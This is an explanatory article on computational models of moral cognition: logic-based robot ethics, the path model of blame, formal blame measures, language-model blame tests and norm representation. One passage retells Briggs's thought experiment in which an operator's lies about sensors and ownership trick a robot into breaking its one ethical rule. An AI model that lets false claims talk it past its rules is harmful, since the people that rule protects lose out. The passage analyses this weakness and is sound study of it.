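# Paul Bello and Bertram Malle on computational approaches to moral cognition

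## From ethical rules in logic to human moral psychology, 2005 to 2013

Machine ethics is the attempt to build artificial agents with moral capacities, usually by drawing on one or more ethical theories. Paul Bello, a cognitive scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, started out in formal logic and later turned to computer models of the human mind. Bertram Malle, a moral psychologist at Brown University, studies how people follow norms, judge one another and assign blame. Their survey of machine ethics, *Computational Approaches to Morality*, is chapter 31 of *The Cambridge Handbook of Computational Cognitive Sciences*, which Ron Sun edited and Cambridge University Press published online on 21 April 2023.

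Bello and Malle divide morality into five phenomena: moral behavior, moral judgments, moral emotions, moral sanctions and moral communication. Malle and Robbins (2025) explain the same division at more length in *Modern Moral Psychology*. Moral behavior includes moral decision making, in which people choose their own actions in light of moral norms, and unintentional acts such as negligence. Moral judgments are evaluations of events, acts or people against moral norms. Some are quick and simple, but blame is slower because it builds on the simpler ones. Moral emotions include guilt and outrage, and psychologists have long argued over whether such feelings produce moral judgments or follow from them. Moral sanctions are social acts that express a judgment and impose some burden on the offender, from a complaint to a formal punishment. Moral communication includes criticism, excuses, apologies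 and forgiveness.

Malle and Robbins hold that the mental processes behind a person's behavior differ from those behind an onlooker's judgment of it, so a finding about one need not hold for the other. A program that reliably picks the right action may therefore be useless for judging a person who picked the wrong one.

In the chapter's summary, Bello and Malle trace computational work on morality to two sources, empirical moral science and philosophical ethics. Philosophers have long concentrated on decisions, and most of the programs deal with decisions too. Many are rule-based systems with roots in formal logic. Others use neural networks, comparison with past cases or, more recently, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and punishments which actions to take. Programs that make moral judgments are rarer. Such judgments can require causal reasoning, counterfactual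 reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and theory of mind (also called mindreading), the capacity to infer what others believe, want and intend. Bello and Malle found a few models of blame and even less work on emotions, sanctions and communication.

### Acting only on proof

Bello's first papers on the subject belong to the largest group, logic for decisions. He wrote them in 2005 and 2006 with Selmer Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas, and by the second paper all three worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They wanted to know how people could be sure in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), they proposed letting robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic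 logic".

Deontic logic is formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The simplest version, standard deontic logic, needs only one new operator, O, where O(P) reads "it ought to be the case that P". An act is then forbidden if its absence ought to be the case, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Two axioms do most of the work:

- O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q)). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be.
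- O(P) → ¬O(¬P). If P ought to be, then its opposite ought not to be.

A further rule makes every theorem obligatory. It covers only what one can prove, so one cannot infer that something ought to happen merely because it does.

In this method, people first choose an ethical code and write it in English. Bringsjord and colleagues did not favor any one ethical theory, and would even let a hospital combine them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a duty-based one for mercy killing. Engineers translate the code into formulas. They add general truths about time, events and actions (for example, if moment A is later than B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C) and then local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, uses all of this as premises and tries to prove that a proposed action is permissible. If the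 automated tools can't determine whether it is, the robot stops acting and human overseers work out the answer.

Bringsjord and colleagues defended this approach mainly on the grounds of trust. An engineer who only tests a robot has to infer future success from past success, and a robot can pass every trial and still fail on the next occasion. A proof guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. They also pointed out that ethicists already argue in explicit statements and draw inferences from them. They wanted step-by-step proofs that a human overseer could read.

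Their worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and could end that support to free organs for five people on waiting lists. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. Standard deontic logic does not represent agents, so the example uses a richer system, developed by the philosopher John Horty, which can express that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens. Of the four candidate codes, two are harsh. One requires the first robot to end life support, and the other also requires the second robot to delay the drug. A third code requires the second robot not to delay the drug and places no duty on the first robot. The fourth adds a duty on the first robot to keep life support going.

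The system then checks, for each code, whether the best outcome follows, in which both patients are cared for. It follows only under the fourth code. Everything in the third code is humane, but the code fails because it does not bind the first robot. It is useful for a hospital to learn this before it switches the robots on. But people had already ranked the outcomes and written the codes, and the example also assumes that the robots carry out certain strict obligations. The proof shows that a given code leads to the outcome people prefer, and Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately left to ethics the question of whether people prefer the right one.

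### When someone has already failed a duty

Bringsjord and colleagues published the article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and acknowledged where the method was weak. Even if the robots never do wrong, the humans around them will, and a robot must then work out what ought to happen next. Philosophers call what someone ought to do after failing in a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that simple deontic logic handles these obligations badly. In the hospital version of the problem, a surgeon named Jones has a duty to operate. Let s stand for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he will perform it".

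1. O(s): Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient so.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not operate.

This situation is ordinary and has probably occurred. Yet the first axiom turns line 2 into O(s) → O(t). With line 1, that yields O(t), meaning Jones ought to tell the patient. Lines 3 and 4 yield O(¬t), meaning he ought not to. The second axiom rules out having both, so four sentences that can all be true produce a contradiction.

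This is a serious problem for a robot that acts only on proof, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A prover with these four sentences among its premises could prove that every action is permissible, including those the code is meant to prevent.

Rewriting the third line as O(¬s → ¬t), to match the second, does not fix the system. The contradiction disappears, but the new line already follows from line 1, so it adds nothing, and the logic still yields O(t), a duty to announce an operation that is not going to happen. This is because O describes what holds in a faultless world, where Jones operates. The logic cannot express the best course open to Jones if he does not operate. Other deontic logics can, by tying obligations to circumstances. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and mechanize some of these logics, and researchers building later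 logic-based systems took up the same task.

They listed two more difficulties. Richer logics make proofs slower, though they guessed that a realistic application would need no more than four million formulas and thought that manageable. They also noted that the method cannot work in situations for which people cannot formulate an ethical code, and advised keeping robots out of life-or-death situations of that kind.

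### Knowing what other people think

A prover can also reach wrong conclusions because someone gives it false information. Gordon Briggs of Tufts University illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. His robot's only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Because there is only one rule, the robot's ethical reasoning is trivially perfect.

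Briggs describes a robot whose operator orders it to knock down a red tower of soda cans that belongs to someone else. The robot refuses, but when the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, it obeys. The designers then make the robot trust its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, and the robot knocks it down again. In the next version, the robot stops believing anyone who has ordered something forbidden. This stops the liar, but it also prevents an honest user who forgot which tower was whose from explaining the mistake. To tell the two apart, the robot would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realizes what his command will do, and whether he wants it done anyway. Briggs ran no experiment, but the example supports his case well because nobody can blame the failures on a disputed point of ethics.

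Bello had been working on mindreading for some years, starting from child psychology. By 2007 he was at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, where he and two colleagues built a computer model of how children come to understand false beliefs. In the classic test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While the doll is away, somebody moves the marble to a box. When asked where the doll will look for the marble, very young children tend to point to the box, where it really is, while somewhat older children point to the basket. Most explanations relied on either a kind of theory about minds or the ability to imagine oneself in another person's place. In *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis instead explained the development by two more general capacities, attention and association.

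Models like this are part of a wider search for a cognitive architecture, a computational theory of the mind's fixed structure (its memory, attention and inference). Researchers then model particular tasks within that architecture. They can make a model of one task fit its data in many ways, but an architecture is harder to adjust because the same memory and attention have to support everything else the mind does.

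### The turn to human data

Bello and Bringsjord brought these interests together in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, published in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013. The paper is a plea to other machine ethicists, and it starts from the third difficulty of 2006. A machine that makes moral judgments needs some working notion of free will, of what a person is, and of who can do wrong or be wronged. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these, and Bello and Bringsjord did not expect them to agree on one. They also had no hope of a machine that would always do the right thing by some general ethical theory and explain itself in terms a human partner could understand.

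Bello and Bringsjord proposed that machine ethicists accept constraints from data on human moral cognition. Researchers would study the folk concepts behind people's moral intuitions, meaning everyday ideas of self, cause and responsibility, and how those concepts depend on human cognitive architecture. Bello and Bringsjord contrasted this approach with the idealized rational actor of much philosophical ethics. In 2006 experts were to write a finished ethical code and hand it over, whereas this proposal made ordinary people's thinking something to model.

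Their case study dealt with intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. If a man's hand shakes with fear and he drops a vase, for example, did he break it, or did the fear? People differ over such questions. Bello and Bringsjord suggested that much of the variation might come from an interplay between mindreading and the way the mind organizes its concepts. To explore the idea, they added constraints to the 2007 model from the theory of psychological distance, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in 2010. According to that theory, people think more abstractly about what is remote from them in time, space or social terms, and more concretely about what is close. An observer who feels close to the man might then attend to the fear and the shaking hand, while a more distant one might see only a man who broke something.

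Bello and Bringsjord called their results initial. As a methodological lesson from them, they suggested that researchers can learn about cognitive architecture from work on folk concepts, and that an architecture gives researchers a more systematic way to interpret what people report. That seems about right for one case study, which makes the approach look workable but leaves open whether the same mechanisms would account for other moral intuitions.

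An obvious objection to all this is that human intuitions are often biased and sometimes wrong. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two early figures in machine ethics, aim to create ethical agents that do not rest on what Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call the "imperfect" patterns of human behavior. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a slide talk from his time at the Office of Naval Research, Bello quotes the story of Juliet, a white philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but whose Black students never look bright to her. He asks his audience what Juliet believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a Black student in her class would trust her. He was illustrating how hard it is to attribute mental states, but the example also supports the objection, because a machine that took its standards from Juliet's spontaneous judgments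 would adopt her prejudice too.

The aims of the 2013 paper suggest a reply. Bello and Bringsjord cared about explanations that a human partner can follow, and people follow explanations that use their own concepts of cause, intention and self. A machine therefore needs an accurate picture of those concepts, including their errors, even if its designers reject them. Similarly, a physics teacher needs to know pupils' mistaken beliefs about falling bodies but need not share them. This seems a good answer for explanation, but it does not settle which judgments the machine should act on. If a machine acted on one set of principles and explained itself in terms of another, its explanations would be easy to follow but misleading.

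### The Navy as funder

The military funded this research from early on. A grant from the Air Force's laboratory in Rome paid for part of the 2006 work. Bello later became director of computational cognitive science and AI at the Office of Naval Research, which funds much of the US Navy's science. The office had funded cognitive architectures for more than 20 years, according to its fact sheet *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, which lists Bello as the contact. One of the sheet's research goals is to represent mental states within an architecture, so that a machine could track what its user believes and wants.

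The slides with the Juliet example are undated, but in them Bello describes the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, as newly issued, and it was first issued in November 2012. He dismissed existing military work, which formalized regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, as "point solutions". In his view, none of it showed "anything like general moral competence or commonsense". He made this case briefly on a slide, as a program manager arguing for new research, and cited no tests of particular systems. The same criticism would apply fairly well to his own hospital example of 2006. Bello also wanted to extend the subject beyond lethal force to disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots, and he called for research on moral concepts, emotions, explanation, and reasoning and judgment. He credited Malle for one slide, about blame.

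On 9 May 2014, Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer announced in *Teaching robots right from wrong* that the Office of Naval Research would fund a joint project on robots capable of moral decisions. The Wikipedia article *Machine ethics* gives the sum as $7.5 million over five years. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project, with Malle and Bringsjord as co-leaders. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Teaching robots right from wrong*, Bello directed the award as program officer. Bello, who had asked machine ethicists to learn from psychology, therefore oversaw the funding of a team that included his former co-author, Bringsjord, and his future co-author, Malle. This shared history partly explains the agreement between their later papers.

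The project still used logic. Bringsjord planned a fast check on every decision a robot made, followed by slower, deeper reasoning when the check raised a doubt, because he thought no finite list of rules could cover everything that happens in war. In one test case, a robot medic taking urgent medicine to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thighbone. The robot has to decide whether it should stop and, if only traction will prevent fatal bleeding, whether it may cause him the extreme pain that traction brings.

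Malle's job was to find out what moral competence consists of in people. In an interview with Brown University he listed knowledge of a community's norms, the ability to guide one's own behavior by them and to notice and evaluate other people's violations, and a vocabulary for talking about violations, for instance to justify or apologize for them. He thought that looking for a single moral module in the brain and trying to build one into a robot were equally grave mistakes. He expected a network of processes instead. His laboratory had already compiled a first moral vocabulary from sources ranging from a thesaurus to everyday conversation, and it was beginning to formalize its theory of blame so that a computer could use it.

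## Blame: a psychological theory and attempts to compute it, 2014 onwards

The robot medic in the 2014 project only had to choose its own action. Suppose it had instead learned that a human medic drove past the wounded Marine, and had to work out how much blame the medic deserved. It would need to know whether stopping would have saved the Marine, whether the medic saw him, what the medic was trying to do and whether the medic had any choice. Bello and Malle found so few programs that judge partly because of demands like these. Such a program has to infer someone else's goals and beliefs, whereas a program that chooses its own action can look up its own.

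### Four kinds of moral judgment

The amount a program has to infer depends on the kind of judgment. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes four classes that psychologists often lump together. Evaluations are judgments that something is good or bad, and they can be about anything, including a broken leg. Norm judgments are about whether an action is permissible, forbidden or required, and people usually make them before anyone has performed the action. Wrongness judgments are about intentional actions that broke a moral norm. Blame judgments are about a person, cover accidents as well as intentional acts, and use the most information.

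The evidence for separating all four judgments is mixed. In one study, participants considered a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Sixty-five percent said switching was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of a second group should have called switching wrong, but 49 percent did. Other researchers, however, found nearly identical ratings for wrong, forbidden and blameworthy. Malle suspects that they blurred the difference by asking only about past actions and using only rating scales. The evidence for separating blame is clearer, because blame shifts more than the other judgments when the outcome of an action changes.

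Malle also orders the classes by speed, giving 300 to 600 milliseconds for evaluations, 800 for wrongness and 1,600 for blame. This comparison is shaky because the figure for evaluations comes from early electrical responses in the brain. People need about 1,600 milliseconds to report that something is bad, as long as they need for blame.

### The path model

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) present the path model, an account of the steps by which an onlooker comes to blame someone. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a painkiller and the patient dies.

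First, the onlooker has to notice that something has violated a norm. Malle and colleagues consider this easy. People with autism can do it, so it does not seem to require theory of mind. Psychopaths can also do it, although they do not respond emotionally to other people's distress. Next, the onlooker asks whether an agent caused the event. If an infusion pump failed by itself, the onlooker may feel sad or angry but has nobody to blame. If the nurse caused the overdose, the onlooker asks whether she gave it intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

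If she did, the onlooker considers her reasons. She may have believed only a very large dose would relieve the patient's agony, or she may have stood to inherit his house. Reasons the community accepts can reduce blame to almost nothing, and selfish or vengeful ones increase it.

If she gave the overdose by accident, she had no reasons for giving it, so the onlooker asks instead whether she had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Her job establishes the obligation. Her capacity depends on what she could have known and what she could physically have done. She might not have been able to know about the overdose if the pharmacy had mislabeled the vial, or to check the dose if the scanner was broken. Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because obligation usually takes less information to establish. The onlooker blames her for the death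 only if she should have prevented it and could have done so.

People don't always work through every step. When they hear of a school shooting, they can tell at once that someone caused it, intentionally and without justification. Malle and colleagues suggest that many of the instant verdicts other psychologists attribute to moral intuition arise in the same way, because the stories in those experiments supply all the information in advance.

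The steps also help people justify blame to others. Blame can damage the person who receives it, so others expect the blamer to give grounds. People may accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why" as a judgment of an act, but they don't accept blame without reasons. A machine that followed the path model could give the grounds people expect, because it would have used the same information to reach its judgment. A programmer would still have to add a lot, because the model is laid out like a flow chart but has no numbers for how far a good reason lowers blame, or for how probable an intention must be before the onlooker treats it as settled.

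### Testing the order and the fork

Malle and colleagues tested the order of the steps with two kinds of experiment. In one, participants read about a norm violation and could ask any question to find out who or what was to blame. In the other, they accepted or declined offers of particular kinds of information. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about its cause. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and if it was, they asked about the person's reasons. Their responses to the offers followed the same order, even when they had only two seconds to respond. The order was less clear for accidents, where participants often asked whether the person could have prevented the event but also asked for background details and about other people who might have been involved.

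A less obvious prediction from the fork is that changing branches should take time. Participants read or heard, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and said how much they blamed him. Some then learned of a reason Eric had for doing it, which should move them to the other branch. Others learned whether he could have prevented it, which should keep them on the same branch. Participants took longer to revise their judgment when they had to change branches. Surprise could have caused the delay, so the researchers ran a version in which most stories required a change of branch, and the delay remained. People still revise their judgments quickly, in about 2.5 seconds according to Malle.

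These results support the path model well, although they come from the laboratory that proposed it and from short stories about strangers.

### Does a wish to blame come first?

In the psychologist Mark Alicke's darker view, the culpable control model, onlookers react at once to the harm or to the sort of person involved, and the reaction makes them want to blame someone. They then interpret the facts about cause, intention and foresight in whatever way supports the blame. In a frequently cited experiment by Alicke, participants saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of an accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. In another, a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend,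 picking up clothes for her.

Malle and colleagues reply that participants may be drawing sensible inferences. A man with cocaine to hide may well drive faster and pay less attention. The homeowner who shot the boyfriend was mistaken about who was in his house, which raises the question of whether he should have checked. In studies that included a control group with no information about the victim, a sympathetic victim typically did not raise blame significantly, whereas a criminal one lowered it. The reverse would be expected if participants wanted to blame. Malle and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between outcome severity and blame was only 0.17.

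A weakness of this reply is that if any detail about a person counts as evidence about his state of mind, hardly any experiment with invented stories could reveal a bias, as Malle and colleagues more or less admit. Such experiments can't rule out a bias either.

Their own experiments on revised judgments are better evidence. If people wanted to blame, they would cling to a harsh judgment when they heard mitigating facts and readily abandon a mild one when they heard damning facts. Across four studies, participants adjusted their blame as readily in one direction as in the other, and their average blame matched that of a control group that had received all the facts at once. Malle later accepted that motives can distort blame, particularly when people have to imagine what someone could have known or done. He thought the most direct test would measure onlookers' first reactions separately from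 their blame and track the inferences that follow. The path model seems about right for people with clear facts and no stake in the case, and Alicke may be right about some other people. A program that followed the path model faithfully could therefore be more even-handed than the people whose blame it was meant to predict.

### Blame from orders and objections

Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch had a working program two years before the path model appeared. Their paper, *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (2012), drew on older theories of blame by the psychologists Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner. They illustrated the program with virtual soldiers from a leadership training system.

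In their example, a student plays a lieutenant whose troop has to reinforce another unit. He orders his sergeant, a virtual character, to send two squads ahead. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces and proposes sending one. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant obeys under protest, passing it on to a squad leader. The troop ends up split, which the sergeant considers a bad outcome.

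The program draws its conclusions largely from the conversation. An order shows what the speaker intends, and an order from a superior puts the hearer under an obligation. From the sergeant's warning, the program infers that the lieutenant knows what will happen. The sergeant's counterproposal shows that he does not intend to send two squads, so when he obeys, the program infers that the lieutenant coerced him. It also infers that the lieutenant intended the split, because he rejected an alternative that would have avoided it.

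To assign blame, the algorithm starts with the squad leader, who carried out the action, and checks whether anyone coerced him. The sergeant did, so it moves up to him and then to the lieutenant, where it stops. The degree of responsibility is high if that person intended the outcome, low if he did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program multiplies this by how good or bad the outcome is to calculate credit or blame.

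Mao and Gratch compared the program's answers with those of 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California, using four versions of a story about a company plan that may harm the environment. Thirty people answered questions about each version. On yes-or-no questions about what the characters knew, wanted, intended or had to do, the average agreement between program and participant was 0.732 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In every version, the program also picked out the character whom participants blamed more.

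Participants divided blame more evenly than the algorithm does. When the chairman ordered the program and the vice president carried it out, participants rated the chairman's blame at 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the vice president's at 3.77. The algorithm is even cruder about accidents, since it would give the nurse a low degree of responsibility whether she had skipped an obvious check or done everything she could. Mao and Gratch also say that they did not model justifications and excuses.

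### Blame as a difference in probability

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner started from probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did, a, with something else the person could have done, a′. Let φ be the bad outcome. The first quantity is how much likelier a made it:

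δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

The second allows for the possibility that a′ would have demanded a great deal. Let c(a) be the cost of an action to the person, and let N be a number larger than any of these costs. Then the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

and the overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative a′ gives. A larger N makes cost matter less.

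In one of their examples, six people will die if someone does nothing. If she pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. She does nothing. If both options cost her the same, her blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the other five deaths it is 0, because she could not have prevented them. If pulling the lever would have cost her 5 units more than doing nothing, and N is 10, the second factor is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5, and her blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.4.

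Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow blame to be calculated with probabilities other than the person's own. If a doctor honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. The same method covers a nurse who did not read a label. But the formula does not include duties, so the person setting up the calculation has to decide that she should have read it. A visitor at the bedside who could have spotted the mistake just as easily would come out as blameworthy as the nurse.

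Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. They leave open how to combine the two, which leads to some odd verdicts. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but a third man, Black, would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died either way, and Jones's blameworthiness is 0 even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. The path model gives Jones maximal blame because he caused a death intentionally and without justification, and most people would probably agree. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that others might call what they measure "responsibility", a word Malle and colleagues had avoided because researchers had used it for cause, obligation, intention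 and blame.

| Step in the path model | Mao and Gratch | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|
| Norm violation | Uses an outcome that the observer dislikes | Takes the bad outcome as given |
| Cause | Traces who acted and who coerced whom | Uses a separate definition of cause |
| Intention | Infers it from actions and conversation | Defines it, but keeps it apart from blameworthiness |
| Reasons | Omits justifications | Counts the cost of alternatives, but no other justification |
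| Obligation to prevent | Covers only duties that orders and requests create | Omits it |
| Capacity to prevent | Infers foreknowledge and alternatives, but does not grade accidents by them | Covers it through the probabilities of alternatives |

The two models partly complement each other. Mao and Gratch's program can work out what people knew and intended, which the formula takes as input, while the formula can grade blame for an accident. A combined model would still lack justifications, a general account of duties, and any norms to start from.

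### Language models as judges

Mao has since turned to language models, which developers do not program with a theory of blame. He co-authored *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and his soldier know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building. The models had to rate each man's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

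The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human answer 58 percent of the time. The two psychology experts who supplied the answers had agreed with each other on 86.8 percent of the questions. The researchers dropped the questions on which the experts differed, so the models fell well short of human agreement even on the clearer cases. Two experts' answers are also limited evidence of how ordinary people would answer.

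Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small language models for factors that theories of blame have in common. In the larger of these models, a simple classifier could detect with close to 90 percent accuracy whether a character had acted intentionally or had an obligation. Artificially strengthening either factor tended to make the verdicts harsher, and weakening it tended to make them milder, as the theories predict. Foreknowledge and control, which make up capacity in the path model, had less consistent effects. The researchers tested whether each factor changes blame in the predicted direction, but their results don't show whether a language model does anything like following one path for intentional acts and another for accidents.

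### Emotions, sanctions and communication

*Computational Approaches to Morality* cites little work on moral emotions, sanctions and communication. One example is a 2009 proposal by Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam to modify a robot's behavior through moral emotions. A program that computes blame would help with all three topics, but only to a limited extent.

Mao and Gratch hoped that judgments of responsibility would help virtual characters show anger or guilt at the right moments. But people can be angry without blaming anyone, as when they get angry at bad weather or physical pain, and they can be angry without knowing why. A model of anger therefore needs to include causes other than blame.

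Blame does not automatically lead to punishment either. *Behavior* (2025), part of a handbook that Malle edited with Philip Robbins, covers experiments in which people divide money and can respond to unfair offers. People punish much less when they can send the offender a message of disapproval. Given more options, they choose to compensate the victim without punishing the offender about 65 percent of the time, even when punishment is free. These are laboratory games, but they suggest that a program should not convert blame into punishment at a fixed rate.

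The path model is most useful for communication, because the usual replies to an accusation correspond to its steps. The nurse can deny that she caused the death, say that she could not have known about the label, or argue that she had a good reason for the dose. A program that kept track of these steps could identify which part of the accusation her reply challenges, and revise its judgment if the reply is sound.

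Malle cites studies in which people judged either a human or a machine in a moral dilemma. People's views on what should be done were the same for both, but they granted the human and the machine different justifications and blamed them differently as a result. A robot could therefore make the choice people say it should make and still be blamed more or less than a human who made the same choice. Designers of a robot that has to defend its own conduct would have to find out which justifications people accept from a machine, since those they accept from a human nurse may not work.

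## Norms: what a machine would have to represent, 2019 onwards

A program that assigns blame has to start from a norm that someone has broken. A robot that works among people would also need norms to guide its own actions, but psychologists had no detailed account of how people represent them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sets out what such an account would have to cover and what it would require of a machine.

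### What counts as a norm

They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. Prevalence is the extent to which people follow the norm, and normative demand is how strongly they require it of one another.

Unlike preferences and habits, norms are things people demand of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference because they don't insist that others do the same. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Values such as fairness are broader than norms and cover many actions in many contexts, so a newcomer to the coffee shop couldn't work out where to stand from "be fair" alone.

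To comply with a norm, a person has to know that others follow it and demand it, and has to act for that reason. A customer who happens to stop behind someone else to read the menu is not complying with the norm of queuing. Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might never need it to uphold a norm.

The definition doesn't require a norm to be good. Many people once followed and demanded racially segregated seating on buses. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticize the common assumption among robot researchers that norms represent good behavior which robots should learn. A robot that followed every norm fitting the definition would take on its community's faults.

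### Types, contexts and prevalence

Malle and colleagues list six properties of norms, some derived from the definition and others added to it. One is that norms come in at least three types (prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions), so a machine has to record which type applies to an action.

Norms are also specific to contexts. In preliminary research, people stated the prescriptions that applied to everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 percent of these norms applied to only one context. A third property is prevalence. Among the top eight prescriptions or prohibitions for various scenes, prevalence ranged from 94 percent for the first to 21 percent for the eighth.

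Malle and colleagues don't say how many participants or scenes these figures are based on, or how they decided that two answers expressed the same norm. The prevalence figures also seem to measure how many people mentioned a norm, not how many obey it. Hardly anyone would think to mention that killing is forbidden in a library, for example, though nearly everyone obeys that norm.

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) ran a fuller test in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. They showed 119 people pictures of four scenes each, from a set of eight that included a library, a restaurant and a cave. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what they were supposed to do, allowed to do or not allowed to do there. Among the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 87.5 percent appeared for that scene alone, compared with 48.8 percent of the ten most common prohibitions.

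In a second experiment, new participants judged candidate actions one by one and accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes. People may therefore name different norms for a library and a restaurant partly because different norms come to mind, even when many apply in both places. The scenes also differed greatly, and two restaurants would presumably share more norms than a restaurant and a cave. Norms do depend on context, but the 95 percent figure probably overstates how much.

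### Degrees of demand

The fourth property is that demand comes in degrees. The deontic logic of the 2006 hospital example had a single operator for "ought", whereas people distinguish what a community suggests from what it requires. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), ran four studies in which people ranked or rated such expressions. In the last study, participants gave each term a number from 1 to 11 for how strongly a community wants, or tries to deter, the behavior. Malle selected ten terms that people clearly told apart:

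| Prescription | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Participants agreed well on the order, with an average correlation of between 0.74 and 0.83 between one person's answers and the group's. Brown University's list of the laboratory's publications includes a 2023 replication in Turkish by Chi and Aydin. The results are good evidence that people share a graded vocabulary for norms. It is harder to tell whether each norm in a person's memory has a grade attached, because participants rated the words without reference to any particular action.

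Demand usually rises with prevalence, but people may keep demanding something after many have stopped doing it, and they may widely follow a weak norm because compliance benefits them. As a first approximation, Malle, Bello and Scheutz treat demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how severe the consequences are.

### One number for type and strength

A common way to write a norm in logic is C → D(A), where D stands for "prescribed", "prohibited" or "permitted". This means that if the context is C, then A has that status. But in classical logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "If you are on the Moon, you must sing" would be true of everyone on Earth. Such conditionals also lead to the contradictions over contrary-to-duty obligations that Chisholm exposed.

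Malle and colleagues suggest writing D(A, C) instead, which relates an action A to a context C and takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). As an invented example, keeping quiet in a library might get 0.9, reading a newspaper there 0.5 and eating a sandwich 0.2. The machine would estimate how likely it was to be in a library from the features it had found, so these values could apply even if some typical features were missing.

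They also cite Malle's 2018 proposal to add prevalence to the formula by treating it as the uncertainty of the demand value, formally a confidence interval around the estimate.

In simple cases, a single scale from 0 to 1 can represent both a norm's type and its strength. The side of the midpoint gives the type, and the distance from it gives the strength. The scale also handles opposites if the value for not doing something is 1 minus the value for doing it, so if paying for coffee gets 1, leaving without paying gets 0. This works less well for weak norms. If a community suggests holding the door for others, at 0.6, then not holding it gets 0.4 and counts as slightly prohibited, even though people sometimes recommend an action without minding at all if others don't do it.

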